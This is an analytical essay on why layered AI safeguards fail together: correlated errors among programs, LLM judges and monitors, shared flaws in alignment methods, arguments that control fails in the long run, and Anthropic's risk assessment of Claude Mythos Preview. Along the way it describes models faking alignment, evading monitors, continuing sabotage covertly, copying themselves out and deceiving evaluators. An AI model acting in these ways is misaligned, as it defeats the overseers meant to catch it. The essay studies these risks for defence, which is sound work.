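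Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests so that the testing would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

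Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases because of a computer's rounding. More than one student, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two ways this can happen. Programs from both universities shared such faults, so a common teacher can't explain them.

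Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They said that the experiment's student programmers had followed a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the task was too small to allow much variety. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

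In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' earlier studies. They also said that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor changes in how people developed the software would have made little difference to the shared failures.

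The most persuasive part of the reply is about a NASA experiment with 20 programs. The experiment used a method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics helped run it, but it also found that the programs did not fail independently.

Avizienis still had a point that the method was useful, and Knight and Leveson never denied it. A single program in their experiment failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while a majority vote of three failed on 0.004%, about 18 times less often. But someone who assumed the programs failed independently would have predicted a rate of about 0.0001% from their individual failure rates, nearly 40 times lower than the rate observed.

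In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They used the same specification, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the acceptance test. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares the results of the two experiments on a million inputs:

| Programs | Joint failures expected if independent | Actual joint failures |
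|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal (2026) | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python (2026) | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust (2026) | 6 | 424 |

The AI agents' programs failed together less often than the students' programs did. But in Pascal and Rust, the agents' programs failed together about 70 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, compared with ten times for the students' programs. The totals were nearly equal in three programming languages, which suggests that the same few hundred inputs may have caused most of the failures.

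### How often language models make the same mistakes

A developer who uses one model to check another needs the checker to be right when the first model is wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. This may be partly because accurate models get the easy questions right and mainly miss those with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

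*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. It also found that models used as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. So if a developer replaces both a model and its checker with more capable versions, the model may make fewer mistakes, but the checker may catch a smaller share of them.

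Adding more checkers brings quickly diminishing returns. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. They had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. By the formula, the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6.

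All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of these errors are debatable. But the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, so adding the other eight judges barely improved accuracy.

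A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often did not select that answer.

Measuring safeguards in pairs can also miss the risk that all of them fail together. Suppose each of three monitors misses 10% of attacks, and each pair misses 1% of attacks together, as it would if the monitors were independent. With these same figures, all three might never miss the same attack, or they might miss 1% of attacks together, ten times the 0.1% that independence predicts.

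*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations between models can't determine how often a whole group fails together. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, while a calculation from their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. No vote among these models could therefore have been right on more than 94.8% of the 330 problems. With only 17 shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

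### Choosing a different kind of checker

For two safeguards, a simple formula shows how much correlation matters. If they miss a danger with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, they both miss it with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two checkers, one that accepts 10% of false claims and one that accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both. If the weaker checker also makes every mistake the better one makes, the figure is 5%. With a correlation of 0.26 between their errors, it would be 2.2%.

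Taking the checker from another company may do little to prevent shared failures. Gorbett and colleagues found that a checker's own accuracy mattered more than its model family. They trained simple classifiers to tell from the internal activity of 15 models whether each model treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

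Choosing models for measured differences in behaviour seems to work better. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen for their diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The largest drop was on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where the diverse groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong majority answers per 100 questions but left 5.5 more without a majority answer. This is a good trade for a safeguard, as long as the undecided cases go to somebody who can resolve them.

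These studies mostly measured mistakes about facts, reasoning and mathematics. Two monitors' mistakes might overlap more or less when they look for sabotage, so a correlation from a maths test is not a sound basis for calculating the risk of catastrophe. Still, the results make it a poor default to assume that safeguards fail independently.

### Alignment methods with the same weaknesses

The methods developers use to make a model safe in the first place can also share weaknesses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail at once only one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time, the same as a single method, if they always fail together.

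Dung and Mai then examined seven real methods and seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the methods resemble the way models are usually trained today. In the first, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The second uses an AI's ratings instead. The third, weak-to-strong generalisation, uses a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model.

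According to Dung and Mai, all three could fail if:

- the model's abilities jump too far ahead of whoever is supervising it
- the model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals
- training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely
- judging work turns out not to be much easier than doing it
- good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations

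A developer who used all three could describe them as three layers of protection, but any one of these conditions might defeat every layer.

Other combinations looked better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In AI debate, two models argue in front of a human judge, which could expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering changes patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai think representation engineering could withstand most of the conditions that threaten debate, while debate could catch the pretence that might defeat representation engineering. Both could still fail if good behaviour didn't carry over to new situations. Nobody has shown that the two would work together in a leading model.

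Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. They judged whether each condition could defeat each method but didn't estimate how likely that was, so a shared weakness might matter a great deal or hardly at all. They also left out monitoring and other controls on a finished model, which may have different weaknesses than training does. Their list is most useful for finding gaps in a particular company's plan.

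### What counts as an error

Besides independent failures, von Neumann's method needs a clear definition of a wrong answer. A logic gate has one because its inputs determine what its output should be. A stored bit protected by an error-correcting code also has one.

Ellen and Landry argue that error correction becomes much harder above this level. Ellen asked how completely anyone could define the possible errors in a server's software, in a large neural network running on it, and in an economy run by machines. Correcting errors at one level is little evidence that they can be corrected at the next. Every number in a neural network can match the original while the network gives harmful advice. If three copies keep learning from different customers, they will become different, and there is no stored original to show which one learned the right lesson. In an economy, a wave of bankruptcies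 could be a malfunction or a healthy adjustment, and economists might disagree for years about which it was.

Ellen adds that checking takes time. An effect may have spread beyond the checker's reach by the time it has been compared with what people wanted. The checker is also part of the changing system, so something has to check it too.

The best reply is that people can often prevent harm without knowing exactly what the right behaviour is. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that used two separately written programs to control its signals. If the programs disagreed, the signals turned red. The Airbus A310 had two programs to control its slats and flaps, which are movable surfaces on the wings. If the programs disagreed for too long, the system was disconnected, and the crew could still fly and land without it. Nobody needed to know which program was right in either case.

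Some complicated tasks also have answers that are easy to check. A computer can verify every step of a formal mathematical proof, however strange the method that produced it. Developers can also limit how much a system changes by stopping a tested model from learning, confirming that every copy matches it bit for bit, and testing each update as if it were a new system. This gives up some of the benefits of learning but restores much of the stability that makes backups work in aircraft.

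These remedies need a safe way to stop, an answer that somebody can check, or a system that stays the same long enough to test. A coding agent can often meet at least one of these conditions, but a machine-run economy that maintains and redesigns itself, the case Ellen and Landry worry about most, might meet none. Their objection is therefore a good reason not to infer the reliability of a whole society from that of computer memory, but it doesn't show that errors above the bit level can't be corrected.

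### Judging a claim that layers multiply

Suppose a developer says that four layers of protection each miss 1% of dangerous actions, so only one in 100 million gets past all four. The multiplication is valid only if each layer also misses 1% of the actions that got past the layers before it. An assessor should ask for each layer's miss rate on those actions, because its average performance may be a poor guide to how it handles the hardest cases.

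For example, testers could stage 10,000 dangerous actions. If the first layer misses 100, they can run those 100 past the second. If the second misses 30, the two layers together miss 0.3%, which is 30 times the 0.01% that multiplying two 1% miss rates would give. That leaves only 30 cases for testing the third layer and even fewer for the fourth, too few to measure low miss rates. By the rule of three, confirming a joint miss rate no higher than one in 100 million would take about 300 million staged actions with no joint failure. The developer has to support the rest of its claim by arguing why the layers would fail for different reasons.

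The assessor can test that argument by asking which layer would still work under each of Dung and Mai's conditions. If two layers use the same underlying model, training data or login system, the assessor should treat them as one layer until the developer shows that a fault in the shared part can't defeat both.

Random attacks show how often the layers' weaknesses overlap by chance, but a hostile user, or a model that has learned how its monitors react, can search for the overlap deliberately. The testers should include people who know how every layer works and are assigned to find one action that gets past them all. They should also check what happens when the layers disagree, because an alarm can't prevent harm if the system keeps acting while it waits for a response.

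When the developer has no joint measurements, an assessor can reasonably start by assuming that a tenth of failures are shared. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, three programs voting together failed about 6% as often as a single program. In Kohli's panel, all nine judges shared about 16% of the average judge's errors. Under the one-tenth assumption, the developer's four layers together miss about 0.1% of dangerous actions, 100,000 times the claimed rate. The assessor should accept anything lower only if the developer produces evidence for it.

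## Weighing the claim that control must fail in the long run

Safeguards that work well together today might stop working as the system they protect changes. The most pessimistic writers claim that the safeguards on any sufficiently advanced AI must eventually fail. Some appeal to mathematical limits on what anyone can verify, and others to natural selection among the parts of AI systems.

### Yampolskiy's case against full control

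Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, starts with the burden of proof. Computer scientists usually check that a problem can be solved before they invest much in solving it. But Yampolskiy found no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that people can control a superintelligence. He concludes that people can't control one, and that the best they can hope for is "Safer AI".

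The lack of a proof that a problem is solvable doesn't prove that it is unsolvable. Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, on two meanings of "impossible". One is that something is mathematically proven impossible from stated assumptions, and the other is "I can't see any way to do that." Yudkowsky said he had always meant the second, but Yampolskiy wants to establish the first, which is much harder.

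In one of his arguments, somebody orders an AI to disobey. The AI then disobeys whatever it does, so no machine can carry out every order that people can put into words. This is true, but it doesn't show that control must fail, because Chin and colleagues' definition of control requires only attainable goals. A lift is under control even though it can't go up and down at once.

Yampolskiy makes a more serious argument, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. The car could brake at once in the middle of a motorway, pull over at the first safe place, or guess that the passenger needs a toilet and drive to the next rest stop. It could even ignore orders and take the passenger to the gym because exercise is healthy. Yampolskiy argues that the more the car relies on its own judgement, the safer the passenger may be, but the less the passenger controls it.

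The trade-off is real, but people hand over control all the time without losing it for good. Chin and colleagues point out that being in control can't mean actively controlling every component at every moment. A passenger who lets the car choose where to stop still has control in the ordinary sense if they can overrule the car later. The difficult case is a system so capable that people can't tell when to overrule it, or can't do so when it matters.

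### Rice's theorem

Yampolskiy and Landry also appeal to limits on verification, the best known of which is Rice's theorem. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Rice published a proof that no program can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

To prove this, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever erase a certain file. Take any program P, and write a new program that runs P in a sealed simulation and erases the file if P finishes. The new program erases the file exactly when P finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given program will finish. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such test is possible, because someone could write a program that applies the test to itself and then does the opposite of the result.

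The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but programmers can still prove things about a particular program, and they often do. For example, a program whose only loop counts down from 100 will certainly finish. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code, written with the proof in mind.

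An engineer can also allow a checker to answer "don't know". An engineer who runs only the programs it passes will reject some safe ones but won't run any that lack the property. The theorem doesn't determine how many safe programs the engineer would have to reject.

Landry makes the stronger claim that no program can even approximately determine, in time to be useful, whether an arbitrary program has some abstract property. Landry thinks this applies to advanced AI because nobody can predict what a learning system will learn. But engineers don't have to accept an arbitrary program. They can send the AI's payments to the bank through a small, fixed program that blocks any payment above $100. That limit holds whatever the AI learns, as long as the AI can't change the program or pay some other way. A comment under *The Control Problem* acknowledges that Landry's answers on Rice's theorem need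 more explanation.

Today's language models do a fixed amount of calculation to produce each piece of text, so that calculation always finishes and the theorem is not the main obstacle. The main obstacles are that nobody can define "harmful" precisely enough for a proof and that there are far too many inputs to check. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of only ten pieces. These obstacles may last a long time, but they are not a proof of impossibility.

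### Substrate-needs convergence, premise by premise

The theory that Ellen and Landry defend depends less on verification than on selection. In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo sets it out in eight premises and a conclusion, which amount to this:

1. No system can completely sense, model, evaluate and act on its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even a superintelligence can't foresee.
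3. Some of those effects make some of its parts act in ways that favour growth more than the superintelligence intended.
4. Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the original goals.
5. Protecting the original goals against this selection takes more control than any system of any type can have.
6. Parts that serve their own needs most efficiently therefore gradually replace the others.
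7. Silicon machines and carbon-based life have incompatible physical needs.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The superintelligence therefore eventually destroys all biological life as a side effect, whatever values it started with.

"Substrate" means the physical material a system is made of. The theory treats a superintelligence as a population of parts, not a single mind. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, Petillo's introduction to his series of essays, limits the theory to AI systems that together form a self-sufficient machine ecosystem. This excludes a chatbot that depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, though Petillo thinks the same process has already begun on a smaller scale.

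The first two premises are hard to dispute for anything that acts in the open world, and the third and fourth are plausible. Petillo compares the system's parts to cells in a human body. The immune system suppresses most cells that turn cancerous, but some survive and kill the person. He aims only to show that the theory is plausible, so he leaves open whether a superintelligence would suppress its rogue parts better than the body does.

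Petillo treats the seventh premise as uncontroversial, since making computer chips takes temperatures and chemicals that would kill people. But people already live near chip factories because walls keep the two environments apart, so the premise holds only if machines keep expanding. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Sandberg gives a reason to take such expansion seriously. If humanity used 100 times as much energy as it does now, the waste heat alone would warm the world by about one degree, however clean the energy source. At 2% growth a year, reaching that level would take about 230 years. Another tenfold increase would take about 115 more and might add roughly ten degrees.

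Unlimited growth of machines on Earth would eventually be incompatible with human life, but that doesn't show that machines must grow without limit. One critic suggested that the machines could move elsewhere in the solar system. Ellen replied that a population of competing parts doesn't make decisions as a whole, so even if most left, those that stayed and used the Earth's resources would multiply.

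### Selection on effects nobody measures

Selection requires only that parts differ, that copying preserves their differences, and that those differences affect which parts remain. The parts don't have to want to survive. Petillo notes that the differences could come from code that a system learns or from new ways of connecting its components, and needn't be random errors like mutations in DNA.

Suppose a company uses thousands of AI agents to maintain its software. Every month it retires 10% of them and copies the remaining agents to replace them. One version happens to write code that is slightly harder to separate from the rest of the software, so staff retire only 9% of its agents each month. If this version starts as 1% of the agents, it will make up half of them after about 35 years. Every agent may do its job well, and the company's quality checks don't measure how hard an agent is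 to remove.

Now suppose that a monthly audit finds and deletes just 2% of that version's agents. Its share of all agents then shrinks. If 0.01% of the ordinary agents also turn into this version each month, its share settles at about 1%. This supports the objection that control can suppress harmful variation faster than it spreads, without catching every case.

But the audit works only if somebody knows what to look for, and it creates a new selection pressure, because any agents with a form it never detects will keep spreading. Ellen makes the same point about tools for inspecting neural networks, arguing that if researchers remove the harmful structures they can see, the ones they can't see are left to grow in influence.

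People can limit selection without knowing which effects it acts on. Makers of yellow fever vaccine, which contains a weakened live virus, used to grow each batch from an earlier one, and the virus changed over successive batches. In 1941, one variant caused brain inflammation among people vaccinated in Brazil. Manufacturers then began growing every batch from a stored stock and limited the number of growth steps between the stock and the vaccine.

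The software company could similarly replace all its agents once a year with copies of a tested original. The hard-to-remove version would then grow by only about 14% before each reset wiped it out. The reset wouldn't undo changes outside the agents, such as the tangled code they had written. A self-sufficient machine ecosystem would have nobody outside it to perform the reset, unless its builders had designed an automatic reset that selection couldn't remove.

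### The disputed fifth premise

Ellen's main argument for the fifth premise is that control and selection both work through feedback, but selection acts on far more effects. A control system can respond only to effects it can detect, model and correct, while selection acts on any physical effect that helps a component persist or multiply, even if nothing monitors it. Ellen adds that the number of such effects grows faster than the system's ability to track them.

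The difference in range is real, but it doesn't establish which process is stronger. Most of a component's physical effects make no difference to whether anybody copies it. Control can also act directly on the copying. For example, a factory that runs only programs with a valid digital signature blocks altered programs regardless of why they changed. To prove the fifth premise, somebody would have to show that every such barrier must fail soon enough to matter.

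Petillo offers an intuition instead of a proof. A gas contains countless molecules moving chaotically, but their effects average out, so its pressure is easy to predict. Three bodies orbiting one another form a simple system, but small errors in predicting their paths can grow exponentially. He thinks the fifth premise depends on whether the world is more like the gas or the three bodies.

This comparison is about prediction, and control often needs much less of it. The James Webb Space Telescope orbits near a point where the combined gravity of the Sun and the Earth keeps it in step with the Earth. Small errors in its path grow exponentially there, as they do in Petillo's example. Its operators can't predict the path it would take over years without corrections, but they keep it in place by planning a small correction about every three weeks. This works because they know where the telescope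 should be, can measure where it is, and can act before the error gets too large. Any of those conditions might fail for an economy run by machines.

*Lenses of Control* makes a stronger version of the argument. It argues that selection acts constantly on every part of a system and can exploit any flaw in its control, so control has to hold without a break everywhere that matters. Control would then be impossible if one flaw were always enough to defeat it. But the audit example shows that a control system can have permanent flaws and still keep a harmful variant rare.

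### How long it would take

The theory's defenders deny that it needs unlimited time. Remmelt Ellen, in *Limits to Control*, defines "long term" as forever in theory and hundreds of years in practice, and Landry has spoken of a handful of human generations. Neither derives the figure from a measured rate. In the example of the hard-to-remove agents, if their advantage were a hundredth as large, they would take about 3,400 years instead of 35 to reach half the total. Without an estimate of the advantage, defenders can't say which timescale is closer to the truth.

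A critic also pointed out that human birth rates have fallen even though selection favours people who have more children. So intelligent beings' values and choices can work against selection for several generations, the timescale Landry gave. The example doesn't show that they can do so forever, since families that want more children may eventually make up most of the population.

Others objected that, by the same argument, humanity would be doomed even without AI, because people also have unforeseen effects on the world and compete in ways that favour growth. Petillo answered in *Lenses of Control* that people have a counterweight, because destroying the living world would destroy them too. Machines that didn't need the living world would lack this one. A critic replied that a superintelligence might have other counterweights, such as its values and its security system, and that nobody had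 shown these to be weaker than humanity's dependence on nature.

### Whether a capable system would stop itself

If selection would eventually corrupt an aligned superintelligence, the superintelligence should be able to work this out. One commenter compared it to a villager who loves his neighbours and learns that a werewolf's bite will make him kill them at the next full moon. The villager would leave or kill himself before then. Another commenter suggested that a superintelligence could give people twenty years of useful technology and then destroy itself.

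Landry objected that this assumes the system would stay aligned for long enough to act, which contradicts the theory. A system that found alignment impossible might also give up on it and pursue something else. Landry is right that nobody should take lasting alignment for granted. But Petillo had assumed that the system was aligned at first to see whether alignment would be enough, so critics could fairly ask what such a system would do.

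Petillo gave a more practical answer, that it depends on when the system notices. A superintelligence still inside a laboratory could persuade its operators not to deploy it. Once its parts had spread around the world, trying to shut down might make matters worse, because the parts left running would be those hardest to switch off. He also thought that an AI that limited itself for safety might lose out to one that didn't.

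Another proposal was to divide the superintelligence into 100 copies that all had to approve every action. Only one copy would learn anything new at a time. If what it learned led it to propose something terrible, the other 99 would reject the plan and replace that copy. This would preserve the stable reference that error correction needs. But copies that hadn't learned about a new situation might be unable to judge a plan for dealing with it. And because the 99 would be alike, one misleading plan could fool them all.

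### What happened when readers asked for the proof

Petillo wrote that proving the fifth premise was beyond the scope of his essay. A reader took this to mean that somebody had proved it elsewhere and asked for a link. Ellen warned that the answer would "sound unsatisfying" and asked whether the reader would recognise a proof in an unfamiliar notation. Ellen compared the case to Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Bell's theorem in physics, and said that readers first had to spend time understanding the argument's premises, as Sandberg had done in three long calls.

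Ellen then listed what somebody would have to examine, including how much self-sufficient machinery must change, how those changes alter what it does, how many effects selection can act on, and how many a control system can detect and correct. This is a sensible plan for a proof, but not yet a proof. Gödel and Bell published arguments that strangers could check. A formal proof of the fifth premise wouldn't need patient readers either, because a computer could check its steps. People would still have to judge whether its assumptions describe real machines.

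Petillo later called the claim that an AI's complexity outpaces its control a central part of the theory, but said it depended on mathematics beyond what he understood or could write about. He said someone else was working on a proof.

Some researchers have since tried to make the subject more rigorous. *Limits to Control Workshop*, the announcement of a June 2025 meeting in Louisville, listed a talk by Sandberg on theoretical limits and whether "any of them actually tell us anything". The organisers' newsletter, HΩ's *Limits to Control Workshop*, listed two forthcoming papers, one by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron on control limits, and one by Richard Everheart on a logical framework. Nobody appears to have published a proof of the fifth premise.

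### Mathematical models of selection among AIs

Other researchers have modelled parts of the problem, with less absolute results. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) considers AIs that design their successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. An AI's "fitness" is the amount of computing power people give to its descendants.

In the long run, the growth of an AI's line depends on how fast its descendants multiply, not on its own immediate fitness. Suppose one AI doubles its numbers once and its descendants then only replace themselves, while another only replaces itself at first but has descendants that grow by 50% each generation. After ten generations, the first line has doubled and the second has grown about 38-fold. Fitness may fall over time, since an AI won't necessarily design successors as good as itself. But Harris proved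 that fitness approaches the highest level the AIs can reach if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of faithful copies.

Whether that is good for people depends on what they reward. If an AI gains fitness from deceiving evaluators as well as from real ability, selection produces AIs that are both capable and deceptive. Harris suggests rewarding performance on well-defined tasks instead of relying on human judgement. The fittest AIs could still be catastrophic if the task leaves out something important and there is no limit on how bad the consequences can get.

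Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, asked when selection would favour AIs that help people. In their model, copies of an AI can either put all their resources into making more copies or spend a fraction *c* of them helping people. In each generation there is a chance *p* of a shock that disables every copy at once. People then restore the copies that helped them. If people always identify the helpful copies and the AI can't restore itself, its long-run growth depends on the share *f* of copies that help:

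*p* ln(*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *cf*) + a constant

Helping more improves recovery after a shock but slows growth the rest of the time. An AI whose copies never helped would die out at the first shock. Selection favours *f* = *p*/*c*, where *f* is the fraction of copies that help, *p* is the chance of a shock in each generation, and *c* is the fraction of a copy's resources that helping uses. If shocks come in 2% of generations and helping uses 10% of a copy's resources, selection favours an AI in which 20% of the copies help.

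The insurance loses its value as the AI becomes able to restore itself. With the same numbers, selection favours an AI in which no copy helps people once the AI's own capacity for restoration reaches about 20% of what people provide. A growing AI population can have the same effect by spreading a fixed amount of human help more thinly. But if people also reward helpful copies in normal times by enough to offset what they lose by helping, selection favours an AI in which every copy helps.

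Punishing unhelpful copies is less dependable. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, people misjudge 10% of the copies and cut the reproduction of those they judge unhelpful. Selection favours real helpfulness only if the cut is between about 12% and 56%. With a smaller cut, selfish copies still do better, and a larger one favours copies that merely look helpful. If people stop both penalising and rewarding copies, helpfulness can disappear quickly. If being fully helpful reduces a copy's reproduction by 5% per generation, the ratio of fully helpful to selfish copies falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 generations.

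In one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in the timing of the shocks, humans came out ahead within ten human generations in 52%. This percentage isn't a forecast, because nobody has measured the quantities in the model and real AIs don't choose between two simple actions. But both papers weaken the claim that selection by itself leads to disaster, because in their models the outcome depends on who controls the copying, what they reward, and how much the AI needs them. The papers don't refute the fifth premise, which is about machinery that no longer needs people and has effects nobody foresees.

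### Well-behaved systems that change society

A less absolute version of the long-run claim doesn't depend on self-sustaining machines. Each AI system could do what its owner wants while together they move society in a direction nobody chose. Sandberg warned that even fairly safe AI might "shake the world apart at the seams" if it made people better at doing things without making them better at coordinating.

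One of Sandberg's examples is a world where anyone can have unlimited AI lawyers. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of winning $10,000 in a weak lawsuit. Paying a human lawyer $5,000 for that chance makes no sense, but paying $5 for an AI lawyer does. If millions of people do the same, the courts fill up and everyone needs an AI lawyer for protection. No AI has disobeyed anyone, and testing any single one would reveal nothing wrong.

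*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. If AI takes over those roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to human needs. A loss of human influence in one area can also cause losses in another. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies may pay more attention to them than to voters.

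Lo and Zhao's model offers a possible reason why people might not prevent this. Checking which AIs deserve support takes effort, but everyone shares the benefit, so people who skip the checks do better than those who make them. Lo and Zhao model this as selection between kinds of people over generations, but competition between companies could have the same effect within a few years.

Switching everything off may not be practical either. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that control can become difficult even if shutdown stays technically possible, because people need to find the source of the trouble, have the authority to stop it, and keep essential services running in the meantime. For example, hospital staff who have forgotten how to schedule operations without AI can still turn it off, but they may have good reason to keep it running.

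An optimist can reply that societies notice slow harms and correct them. People would still have votes and laws, and they could use AI to spot the problem and negotiate a solution. Sandberg himself hopes for a civilisation in which superintelligence helps to guide and coordinate people, who keep a say in its decisions. Courts could also deal with the flood of weak lawsuits by charging a higher fee. But these remedies depend on people keeping enough influence to use them, and *Gradual Disempowerment* is about how people could lose that influence.

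David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, said after a 2025 workshop that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path in which people's interests are respected after AGI, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. That is a good reason to work on the problem, but not strong evidence that no such path exists, since few people had been looking for long.

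### Testing the long-run claim

The arguments for limits on prediction and universal verification are sound, and so is the argument that selection can favour effects nobody monitors. The fifth premise is a conjecture. Only a proof could establish it for "any system of any type", but experiments could show whether particular designs behave as it predicts.

Researchers could run a closed population of agents that maintain and copy one another. They could give a few agents a harmless trait that makes them slightly harder to replace, without telling the monitoring team what the trait is. They could then measure how fast the trait spreads and how fast the team removes it, and repeat the experiment with larger populations.

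Suppose the trait's advantage was 1% a month among 100 agents, 2% among 1,000 and 4% among 10,000, while the monitors removed 5%, 6% and 7% of the affected agents each month. Removal would exceed the advantage at every size tested. But if the pattern continued, the two rates would meet at 8% among 100,000 agents, and the trait would spread in larger populations. Such a trend would be evidence for the pessimists about that design. If removal continued to exceed the advantage as the population grew, that would be evidence against them, at least for traits of that kind.

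Gradual disempowerment is easier to track, because it would show up in ordinary institutions before it became irreversible. A hospital or tax office could run without its AI systems for one day a year and record which services stopped and how long staff took to restore them. If that time grew from an hour to a week over five years, the institution would be losing its ability to stop using AI, even if every system had passed its safety tests.

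## Deciding whether to build and release a more capable system

A developer whose current model works well must often decide whether the evidence justifies using a more capable one that it has built or could build. The new model may be more dangerous even if it fails less often.

### How a safer model can bring more risk

The expected harm from a system over some period is

failure rate × exposure × average harm per failure

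Suppose a company's AI agent does a million tasks a month and fails seriously once in 100,000 tasks, or about ten times a month. A new version fails seriously only once in a million tasks, but customers like it so much that they give it 100 million tasks a month. The company now has about 100 serious failures a month, because use rose a hundredfold while the failure rate fell only tenfold.

Customers may also trust the new version with bigger jobs. If the average failure used to cost $1,000 and now costs $5,000, the monthly cost rises from $10,000 to $500,000. The company would have had to cut the failure rate 500-fold to keep the monthly cost at $10,000.

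Yet the expected cost of failures per task has halved, from one cent to half a cent. If the failures are misfiled invoices, cost per task is the sensible measure and the company should release the new version. If the failure is a catastrophe that would harm everybody, including people who never used the product, the total expected cost matters more.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. The model's *System Card* (2026) called it the company's best-aligned model so far "by essentially all available measures", but Anthropic also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation, which uses a comparison with mountain guides. A careful, experienced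 guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the experienced guide for harder climbs in more remote places.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili object to comparing the public to climbers with a guide. They argue that climbers choose their guide and their mountain, whereas the public is more like the passengers on an aircraft that has AI for an engine. This is a fair objection about consent, but it doesn't change the risk calculation, because passengers would also be in more danger if having a better engine led the airline to fly through worse weather.

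A model can improve on most measures of alignment and still get worse on an important one. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview did not begin sabotage unprompted. But when testers started it partway through an act of sabotage, it continued at twice the rate of its predecessors, usually covertly.

Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, mainly because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) therefore concentrates on the model's use inside the company. It considers six ways in which the model could make a later catastrophe more likely, such as tampering with safety research, planting weaknesses in code for future models to exploit, or copying itself to an outside computer. It leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. For each of the six,

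chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

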